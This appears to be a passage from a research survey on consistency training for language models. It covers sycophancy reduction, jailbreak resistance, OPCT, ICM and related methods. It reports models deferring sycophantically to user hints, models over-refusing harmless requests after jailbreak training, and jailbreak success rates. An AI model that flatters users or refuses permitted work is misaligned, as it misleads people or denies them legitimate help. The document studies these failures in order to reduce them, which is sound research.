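Pres and colleagues therefore propose a consistency function, φ, that scores a model's answers to several related prompts together. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers are related in the way the prompts require and −1 otherwise. This turns the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues into a training signal. For the MSG questions, answers to prompts that differ only in the user's opinion must have the same meaning. The developer tries to bring E[φ], the average score over the answers the model is likely to give, as close to 0 as possible.

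There are several ways to combine this with an ordinary training objective L(θ), where θ stands for the model's weights and a higher L is better.

| Method | What the developer maximises |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | L(θ), using only weights for which E[φ] = 0 |
| Penalty | L(θ) + λE[φ] |
| Posterior regularisation | L(θ) minus the distance from the model's answers to the nearest consistent ones |

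A hard constraint forbids every contradiction, even if ordinary performance suffers. A penalty allows a trade-off between the two, with λ setting how much weight consistency gets relative to performance. Andrews's penalties could be added to training this way. Posterior regularisation finds the consistent answers closest to the model's current ones and trains the model towards them. ArbitrageForecaster also computed repaired answers but never trained the model on them.

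A φ that compares sampled answers penalises sycophancy but also uncertainty, much as the confidence term in CCS did. Suppose a model calls MSG safe 90% of the time when the user suggests that it is safe, and 40% of the time when the user suggests that it is harmful. One answer drawn from each case will disagree with the other with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, so E[φ] is −0.58. If training moved both figures to 70%, the user's opinion would no longer have any effect, but the two answers would still disagree 42% of the time by chance. E[φ] reaches 0 only when the model always gives the same answer. Comparing the model's probabilities for each answer would avoid penalising uncertainty.

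Like any consistency check, φ doesn't show which answer should change, and a model might satisfy it by never giving a definite answer. Pres and colleagues recognise that training could have this effect, and suggest rewarding helpfulness at the same time. Some answers should depend on context, and they leave open the question of when consistency becomes rigidity. They argue for the approach on the grounds that judging whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing a good answer, so a language model can do the judging.

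They apply the same idea to a model's claims about itself, such as that it gets 70% of maths questions right. As they point out, checking that claim requires knowing the correct answers, so this training needs an outside signal even though they call it self-consistency.

### Ignoring what the user suggests

In practice, developers who train against sycophancy decide in advance which answer should win. They assume that the model answers best when the user hasn't expressed an opinion, and train it to give the same answer when the user has. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, did this in three steps:

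1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its response, including any reasoning it writes out.
2. Add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, choosing the option at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response to the question with the hint.

The training signal doesn't indicate which answers are correct. Because the hints are random, some are right, so training doesn't encourage the model to contradict the user instead of ignoring the hint.

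Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, along with 10,000 ordinary instructions and the model's own answers to them. To separate the effect of consistency training from that of extra fine-tuning, they also trained a control model on its own answers to questions without hints. They then tested both models on new kinds of questions and on eight influences that the training hadn't included.

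| Influence on the answer | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt contains an example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
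| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two texts to compare swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained influences | 43% | 38% | 27% |

(Most figures show how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it that way. For "Are you sure?" and swapped texts, they show how often it changed its answer.)

The model became more consistent under most of the untrained influences, and it improved more than the control did. The clearest exception was the influence of the order of two texts. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is harder because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. If so, the model learned to discount suggestions, which is narrower than learning that irrelevant changes shouldn't affect an answer. Training with dozens of paraphrases of the hint reduced the average effect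 of the untrained influences by 37%, compared with 20% for a single version.

These tests always pushed the model towards wrong answers, so resisting the push means making fewer mistakes of that kind. Whether the model also becomes more accurate on plain questions is a separate matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, measured both on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. They compared the method of Chua and colleagues with a new one that works on activations. The new method minimises

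the average of ‖h(prompt with hint) − h(plain prompt)‖²,

where h stands for the activations at each layer and word position. The activations for the plain prompt come from the original model and stay fixed. The average covers only the words that both prompts share at the end.

| Model | Resists the hint: before | Training on answers | Training on activations | Accuracy without hints: before | Training on answers | Training on activations |
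|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods made the models more resistant to hints, though Gemini had little room to improve. Accuracy on plain questions changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Large gains would have been surprising, because the training targets are the model's own existing answers to plain questions. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, this training teaches it to keep giving that answer when a user correctly suggests Canberra.

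The model that supplies the targets also matters. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers that the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo had given to the plain questions, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

Training Gemma 3 4B to give matching answers to the two prompts pushed its activations for them further apart, and training it to have matching activations barely reduced the loss on answers. Two models that are equally resistant to sycophancy could therefore work in quite different ways.

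Irpan and colleagues applied the same idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. They trained each model to respond to the disguised request as it would to the plain one. For Gemini, training on answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, and the share it answered on one set of these fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The training pairs contained only requests that should get the same response. The researchers left out the usual counterexamples, which should get different responses, to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would help.

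People had more control over the targets in this experiment. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, because otherwise they could have trained it to be consistently unsafe. The danger seems real, since Africa and Mani found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse. But Gautam, Shah and colleagues report in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that in some cases, training against one kind of failure also protected a model against another.

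### Letting the model practise on its own mistakes

A model that learns from recorded answers never has to recover from its own response to a hint. It practises continuing a sensible answer, although on its own it might have started with a bad one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change this. In their method, OPCT, the model being trained (the student) sees the question with the hint and writes its own response. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees the plain question and computes how likely it would have been to write each piece of that response. For each piece, the training signal is

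δ = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability).

Suppose the hint favours C, and the student, which sees the hint, gives C a probability of 80% and D 20%. The teacher, which doesn't see the hint, gives C 10% and D 90%. If the student writes C, δ is log 8, or about 2.1, and training makes C less likely. If the student writes D, δ is about −1.5, and training makes D more likely. The teacher writes no answers of its own, so this is closer to reinforcement learning than to copying. The section after next discusses the difference.

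Han and colleagues compared OPCT with supervised fine-tuning on recorded answers.

| Model | Gives the suggested wrong answer: before | Supervised | OPCT | Same answer with and without the hint: before | Supervised | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 84.3% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 78.4% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 90.3% |
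| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% | 83.0% | 86.1% | 88.8% |

OPCT nearly halved the rate of sycophantic answers, but agreement between answers to the two versions of a question rose by only about six points. After training, one answer in nine still changed when a hint was added, but the net shift towards the suggested answer was about 2.4 points, so much of the remaining inconsistency may have little to do with deferring to the user. As with the earlier methods, accuracy rose on questions with hints and hardly changed on plain ones.

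The hints in the test came from 60 templates and the questions were new, but the test covered the same kind of influence as the training. The jailbreak experiment was a harder test of generalisation. Han and colleagues trained a separate language model to attack each finished model, and gave it up to 40 attempts per harmful request. It broke the untrained models on 94% to 100% of requests. Against OPCT it succeeded on about 1% of requests for Qwen3-8B and none for the other two models. Supervised training held up as well on gpt-oss-20b, but let through 12% and 17% on the two Qwen models. (Other passages of the paper give lower figures for these.)

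OPCT also tends to do less damage to a model's other abilities. Han and colleagues mention that supervised training caused a 28-point drop on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, which OPCT avoided. After jailbreak training, gpt-oss-20b's score on the same problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8% with the supervised method, but only to 88.4% with OPCT. The "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title doesn't hold in every case, though. Qwen3-8B lost 21.6 points on MATH-500 after jailbreak training with OPCT, close to the 23.4 it lost with the supervised method. Its score on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, fell from 57.1% to 37.9%.

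The same procedure can teach a model to use facts it has learned but fails to mention. Here the teacher's prompt contains more text than the student's, instead of less. In one example, a user asks for a toddler's snack made with whole cherry tomatoes, and only the teacher's prompt includes the warning that children under two shouldn't eat them uncut. The student learns to respond as if its own prompt had included the warning. In subject areas that the training hadn't covered, OPCT did better than supervised training on two of three models and equally well on the third. But people chose the safety facts in the teacher's prompts, so this part of the training used outside information about what a good answer should contain.

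### Following what a statement implies

Invariance covers only questions that should get the same answer, but coherence among beliefs is mostly about how different statements support or contradict each other. A model can often recognise these relations even when it gets the facts wrong. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to produce training data.

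The method begins with a seed statement, which the model can write itself. The model then writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates how likely each statement is to be true. A program considers every way of labelling the statements true or false, discards the labellings that break an implication or accept a contradiction, and keeps the remaining one with the highest product of probabilities. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, the model also learns to reject those labelled false.

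Suppose the seed is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model thinks it 60% likely to be true.

| Statement | Relation to the seed | Model's probability | If the seed is true | If the seed is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | | 60% | true, 0.6 | false, 0.4 |
| Australia's parliament meets in Sydney | implied | 20% | true, 0.2 | false, 0.8 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | contradicted | 70% | false, 0.3 | true, 0.7 |
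| Product | | | 0.036 | 0.224 |

The labelling in which the seed is false is about six times more probable, so the model learns to reject a claim it had been inclined to believe. The correction worked because the model's other beliefs about Australia were more accurate. If the model had given the three statements 95%, 90% and 10%, the labelling in which the seed is true would have been more probable, at 0.77 to 0.04, and training would have reinforced the mistake.

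This rule also means that related statements can count against a seed but never for it. Labeling the seed false places no restriction on the related statements, so each can take whichever label the model gives the higher probability. A seed to which the model gives a probability below 50% is therefore always labeled false, however many true statements follow from it.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-2-7B and asking it to judge claims from a dataset called CREAK.

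| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, four labelled examples in the prompt | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 20 labelled claims | 77.2% |
| Seeds only, written by the model | 80.0% |
| Seeds with implications and contradictions, no consistency step | 77.5% |
| Full method | 83.5% |

The full method improved accuracy by 12 points without labelled training claims, though the prompts that elicited the model's judgments contained a few labelled examples. Removing contradictions added six points when the generated statements stayed the same. But training on the seeds alone gave about eight of the twelve points, and the remaining 3.5-point difference isn't statistically significant over three runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on relations between statements. These figures measure accuracy, not how often the trained model contradicted itself.

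Generated implications can be wrong. In another version of the experiment, which used a much larger pool of statements, adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.3%. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when the model first checked whether each one really followed.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a given question under two conditions. The answers to the seed questions that lead the model to that question must be right with probability at least p\*, and seeing a correct seed answer must, on average, multiply the chance of a right answer by at least 1/p\*. For example, if p\* is 80% and the model would normally answer the question correctly half the time, a correct seed answer must raise that to at least 62.5%. Even if the model always failed after an incorrect seed answer, it would be right 0.8 × 0.625, or 50%,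 of the time, so training on these answers would do no harm. Any right answers after incorrect seed answers would be a gain. The proof shows how correct answers to some questions can lead to correct answers to others, but it doesn't show why removing contradictions helps, because the simplified version leaves out the consistency step.

A developer can instead take seeds from a trusted source and fix them as true. This improved accuracy by 3 to 26 points across CREAK and two other tests. One test concerns the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail on "B is A". Such results are better evidence that coherence can spread to statements outside the original training text than they are evidence about truth. This is because most tests of this kind use deliberately false seeds, such as the claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. Given this seed, a model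 does well if it then says that country music and the steam train come from the same country.

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson had measured coherence more directly in 2023. They trained T5 language models on synthetic texts and scored how far the models' degrees of belief violated the rules of logic and probability. The beliefs were inconsistent at first but gradually became more coherent as the models trained on texts they had generated. This is encouraging because the training signal came from the models themselves. However, the original texts were designed for the experiment, so the models did not have to reconcile the conflicting views of millions of authors.

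### Beliefs that drift as the model answers

A model can also be inconsistent over time, even when the question stays the same. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a model to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text, where it can see its earlier answers. The model produced those answers itself, so they contain no new information about the world. Its probabilities may rise or fall after each answer, but a coherent forecaster should not expect them to move in a particular direction, because if it expected to become more confident later, it should already be more confident now.

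Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. If θₙ is the model's set of probabilities after n answers, the condition is

E[θₙ₊₁ | the first n answers] = θₙ.

Suppose a model gives A 60% and B 40%. If its probability for A rises to 70% after it answers A and falls to 45% after it answers B, the expected next value is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 60%, so there is no drift. If the two values were 80% and 50%, the expected value would be 68%. A trader could buy a ticket on A for 0.60 and expect to sell it for 0.68 after the next answer. This trade makes money only on average, unlike a Dutch book, which guarantees a profit.

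Kim and colleagues found such drift in Llama-3.1-8B. Its average probabilities on a commonsense question shifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled down. The drift was much smaller when they put five "seed" answers into the prompt, which they had obtained by asking the model the question separately each time. They then fine-tuned the model with a self-consistency loss, where self-consistency means agreement between its earlier and later answers to one question:

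loss = H(later probabilities, earlier probabilities).

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the earlier probabilities match the later ones. The later probabilities stay fixed during each update, so the model learns to start with the probabilities it would have reached later. The target comes entirely from the model, and the calculation extends at most six answers ahead.

Training on questions from CommonsenseQA (CSQA) greatly reduced the drift on new questions from that dataset and on questions from two others, so the improvement carried over to new subjects. Training a second model gave the same result. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the improvement carried over to other relations, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%.

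These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. A lower Brier score is better, but scores for questions with several options aren't comparable with the earlier scores for yes-or-no questions.

| | Accuracy: TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CSQA | Brier score: TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 0.563 | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 0.625 | 0.522 | 0.643 |
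| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 0.509 | 0.328 | 0.432 |
| After training, one seed | 62.3% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 0.502 | 0.357 | 0.354 |
| After training, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 0.512 | 0.287 | 0.330 |

Accuracy after training was about the same as for a direct answer. The Brier score improved on all three datasets with five seeds, but on only one dataset with a single seed. The trained model used seeds in all these results, although the loss was supposed to make seeds unnecessary.

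The second row raises a more basic doubt about treating the probabilities a model settles into as its true belief, as Kim and colleagues do. Without seeds, the answers from these long sequences were right only half the time on CommonsenseQA, compared with 78% for a direct answer, so later answers aren't automatically a good target for earlier ones.

Kim and colleagues accept that removing drift doesn't guarantee good calibration. A model that ignored its previous answers and always gave A the same probability would satisfy the martingale condition.

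## Labelling data so that the labels predict one another

The consistency training described so far needs questions whose answers constrain each other, such as whether a claim is true and whether its implications are. Most questions aren't logically linked like this. For example, one pupil's answer to a sum can be right whether or not another pupil's is. But if the same teacher marked both, each mark is evidence of how the teacher marks, and someone who has seen enough marks can predict the rest.

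Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, build on this idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a list of claims and searches for "True" and "False" labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The developer chooses what the labels are about (whether a solution is correct, for example) and writes a rule about which labels contradict one another, but nobody supplies correct labels.

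### Scoring a set of labels

For a set D of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D).

A program computes each probability by giving the model the other claims and their labels as worked examples, adding the claim being scored, and reading off how likely the model is to continue with that claim's label. The labels' mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with an α of 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

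They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can statements 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each applies to all four labels in its row.

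| Labels for 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 70% | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 30% | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 95% | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 | −12 |

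The labels in the first row follow one standard, so each is easy to guess from the other three. The second row reverses every label, which is just as systematic, but a pretrained model has learned what "harmless" and "True" usually mean, so it assigns these labels a lower probability. This gives ICM an advantage over contrast-consistent search, whose loss stays the same if the probe swaps yes and no. The labels in the third row favour honesty over lying but cheating over honest work, so they are hard to predict from each other.

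The last row is a degenerate solution. A model that has seen "True" three times predicts it again, whatever the claims are. The penalty for contradictions is meant to exclude such labels, and it does when α is 1. When α is 50, the penalty for two contradictions is too small, and the all-True labels get the highest score. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

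### Searching for the best labels

A thousand claims can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try. ICM instead builds up the set one label at a time:

1. Pick a few claims, usually eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another claim. It may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled claims linked by a rule to labelled ones are 100 times more likely to come up.
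3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), and otherwise undo it.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. T is a "temperature", unrelated to the one used when a model writes text. It starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after a thousand steps, which reduces the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 from 61% to 2%.

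If the first eight labels include a mistake, a correct new label might contradict it and lower the score. Step 4 repairs contradictions before the new label is judged, so the search can change the older label instead. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, starting with eight wrong labels reduced Llama 8B's final accuracy only moderately.

Starting with no labels gave nearly random results, because the model had too little context about the task. Starting with random labels for every claim often trapped the search in a bad solution.

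### How accurate the labels are

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks, using pretrained Llama 3.1 models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model judged whether proposed solutions were correct. On TruthfulQA, it judged whether proposed answers were correct. On Alpaca, it picked the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. In the fourth task, it read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was more likely to be the man's.

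| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| People | | | 65.5% | |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct answers | 78.1% | 92.0% | | 80.5% |

(The figures show how accurate a Llama model was on new examples after learning from each kind of label.)

Without any labels or examples, the models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. Learning from ICM's labels raised these scores substantially. It worked almost as well as learning from correct answers, and better than learning from labels produced by GPT-4o, a larger model that had been trained on human feedback.

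Wen and colleagues found that the models learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with random mistakes. They made the second set by flipping correct labels at random until its accuracy matched ICM's exactly. They suspect that ICM's labels work better because they fit the model's existing idea of what "correct" means. If so, ICM's mistakes also follow a pattern, and fine-tuning will teach the model that pattern too.

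Removing the rule about contradictions reduced accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it made the search almost always give every pair the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's accuracy, and that the rule mainly prevents such uniform labelling. They suggest that mutual predictability may also enforce subtler kinds of consistency that are hard to write as rules.

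### More accurate than people, but not shown to be more coherent

The gender task was meant to test whether ICM can bring out abilities that people lack. Five annotators, all experienced readers and writers, got 60% of the test pairs right, compared with about 80% for the model with ICM's labels. So the model was more accurate than the people whose labels a developer would otherwise have used.

This doesn't mean it was more coherent. The only rule on this task was that if post A is more likely than post B to be by a man, B can't be more likely than A. An annotator who sees a pair and picks one post can't break that rule, so no model could follow it better than people do. Wen and colleagues describe the human labels as perfectly consistent but inaccurate. A fair comparison would need a test that people sometimes fail. For example, people and the model could compare three posts two at a time,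 to see whether either ever ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

The advantage over human labels on Alpaca also needs careful interpretation, because the human training labels came from one person per pair, whereas the "correct" answers in the test were the majority vote of four people. A model that does better with ICM's labels is therefore closer to people's collective judgment, much as the chess models outplayed the people they imitated by leaving out individual blunders. All these figures measure accuracy on separate questions, not whether the fine-tuned models contradict themselves less often.

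### From labels to an assistant

Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a chatbot. Different versions of the paper use different Claude models, and the results here come from the latest version, which uses Claude 4 Sonnet.

The training had two stages. In the first, the pretrained model labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", and Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on these labels to produce a reward model. The second stage was reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. The assistant wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The rewards came from the model's own labels instead of outcomes, but ICM was used only in the first stage.

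For comparison, the researchers trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. A reward model built from the larger Claude 4 Opus then graded both assistants. They scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat.

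The results for the reward models are less favourable to ICM. It slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, but did worse on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models did little better than chance, but the one that combined Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels scored 66%. So human labels helped the stronger model more. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to do better than human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks.

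The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart, and that its reward model was more accurate (75.0% against 72.2%). The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% of comparisons against the human-supervised assistant.

The first version also listed long inputs as a limitation, because ICM has to fit all the labelled examples into one prompt. The latest version avoids this by fine-tuning the model instead of prompting it. It divides the labelled data into several parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. If two labels in a linked group clash, it keeps the one the model is more confident about. This method approximates the original score, since it predicts each label from most of the others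 rather than all of them.

### What ICM cannot find

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that should be impossible for ICM. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than random guessing. The sun-based labels follow a simple rule, so they would be easy to predict from each other once the model had inferred the rule. But nothing steers the search towards those labels, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

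ICM therefore can't teach a model what its users want unless the model already has a prominent idea of it. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried to reproduce ICM with its published code. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on the original paper. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. They confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems. A developer who needs ICM doesn't have the correct answers, so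 they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop the search there.

The search is also slow, because each iteration has to recompute the probability of every label chosen so far. Wen and colleagues report that labelling each example takes two to four iterations, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. The first version of their paper called these iterations "forward passes", which made ICM seem to need much less computation. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end chips.

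They then asked how much of ICM's success simpler methods could explain:

- **Random examples.** They put a few examples with random labels into the prompt, which shows the model the format of the task but not the answers. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, a single one brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples.
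- **Bootstrapping.** They had the model label some claims, then used those labels as examples for the next round. Two rounds were enough to make up much of the remaining gap on GSM8K.
- **Removing contradictions.** When two incompatible answers both came out as true, they kept only the one the model was more confident about. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, repaired this way, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, though not on TruthfulQA.

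None of these methods computes mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may improve it indirectly. On these datasets, a model seems to need little more than a reminder of the task and a way to discard some of its contradictions. The original comparison also understated the untrained model's accuracy. Its prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly with no examples and more with random ones. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% with no examples, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. The model therefore had most of its advantage over people before any search for labels.

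The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in effect also required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their correct labels were the same. If a question comes with five wrong answers, the model must therefore label them all True or all False. Five conflicting answers are unlikely to all be true, so the model can label them correctly without knowing anything about the subject. The rule thus contains information about the correct labels, which might account for some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA.

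The size of the dataset matters too. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When all of these examples were used, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about another 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less, gained nothing or fell to nearly random accuracy. ICM might do better, but Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test it at this scale.

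All of these tests favoured unsupervised methods, because true and false claims were roughly balanced, every claim had a right answer, and truth was the most prominent property the labels could describe. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages, using bootstrapping in place of ICM because it needed less computation and the two had produced similarly accurate labels. In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. The researchers had picked one of the two at random and given it extra punctuation, a different tense or the approval of a character in the prompt. The more noticeable the change, the less accurate the methods became. In another test, the model judged whether news comments had a particular trait, such as being sexually explicit, but most methods sorted the comments by how toxic they were instead.

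This problem also affects contrast-consistent search. Wen and colleagues had hoped that mutual predictability would solve it, but labels that record toxicity predict each other very well. Combining several unsupervised predictors helped only partly.

### The probability of all the answers together

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory of why methods like ICM can improve accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, … as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together:

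χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

This joint log-probability is never above zero, and higher is better. Compatible answers can still be improbable, so it does not measure freedom from contradiction. It also depends on the model. The order of the questions makes no difference to χ for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but this is only roughly true for a language model, and Qiu and colleagues have no bound on the error.

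Qiu and colleagues use the example of the sauces people put on burgers and fries. Each cell gives the probability of a pair of answers, though they allow the zeros to be tiny positive numbers.

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayo** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Fries: other** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

If we ask about burgers alone, mustard has a probability of 0.35 and mayo 0.3. Ketchup is likewise more probable than mayo on fries. A model that answers each question separately could therefore choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, a pair with a probability of 0.175. Mayo on both has a probability of 0.3, which makes it the best set of answers by this measure (χ is −1.74, compared with −2.51).

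The example also shows that the most probable set of answers isn't always the most accurate. Suppose we guess the habits of someone drawn from this population. Mayo on both is entirely right 30% of the time, against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But each mayo answer is right 30% of the time, while the mustard and ketchup answers are each right 35% of the time. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of single answers that are right, so the set with the higher χ has lower expected accuracy here, even though the model's probabilities are perfect. Neither set contains a contradiction, since plenty of people use different sauces.

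### Finding a probable set of answers

Trying every combination of answers is impossible for more than a handful of questions, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. It starts with any set of answers, then repeatedly picks a question at random, discards its answer and draws a new one from the model's probabilities given all the other answers. Under mild conditions, the process eventually visits each set of answers in proportion to its joint probability raised to a power β. When β is high, it spends nearly all its time on the most probable set.

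The process can take a long time when β is large. Suppose the zeros in the table were 0.01 and each 0.175 were 0.165 to compensate. If β is 1 and the fries currently have ketchup, the burger switches to mayo about 3% of the time, and the fries will then probably follow. If β is 10, the process should in the long run spend about 99% of its time on mayo for both, but the chance of that first switch is less than one in a trillion. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and keep β moderate.

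ICM's score is similar to χ, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. In the original table, anyone who puts mayo on one food puts it on both, so each mayo answer predicts the other with certainty and the pair gets a perfect score for mutual predictability. If only one person in a hundred used mayo, the pair would still get a perfect score, but its joint probability would be 0.01 and χ would favour other sauces. A rare but self-contained set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory, could therefore do well on mutual predictability and badly on joint probability. Philosophers have had a related worry about reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit, because beliefs that only support each other may be circular.

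### Why short descriptions might generalise

A probable set of answers also has a short description. With the best possible code, recording a set of answers takes −χ bits, rounded up, so mayo on both takes fewer bits than mustard and ketchup. Statisticians often prefer hypotheses with short descriptions, because a long one can more easily fit the data by accident.

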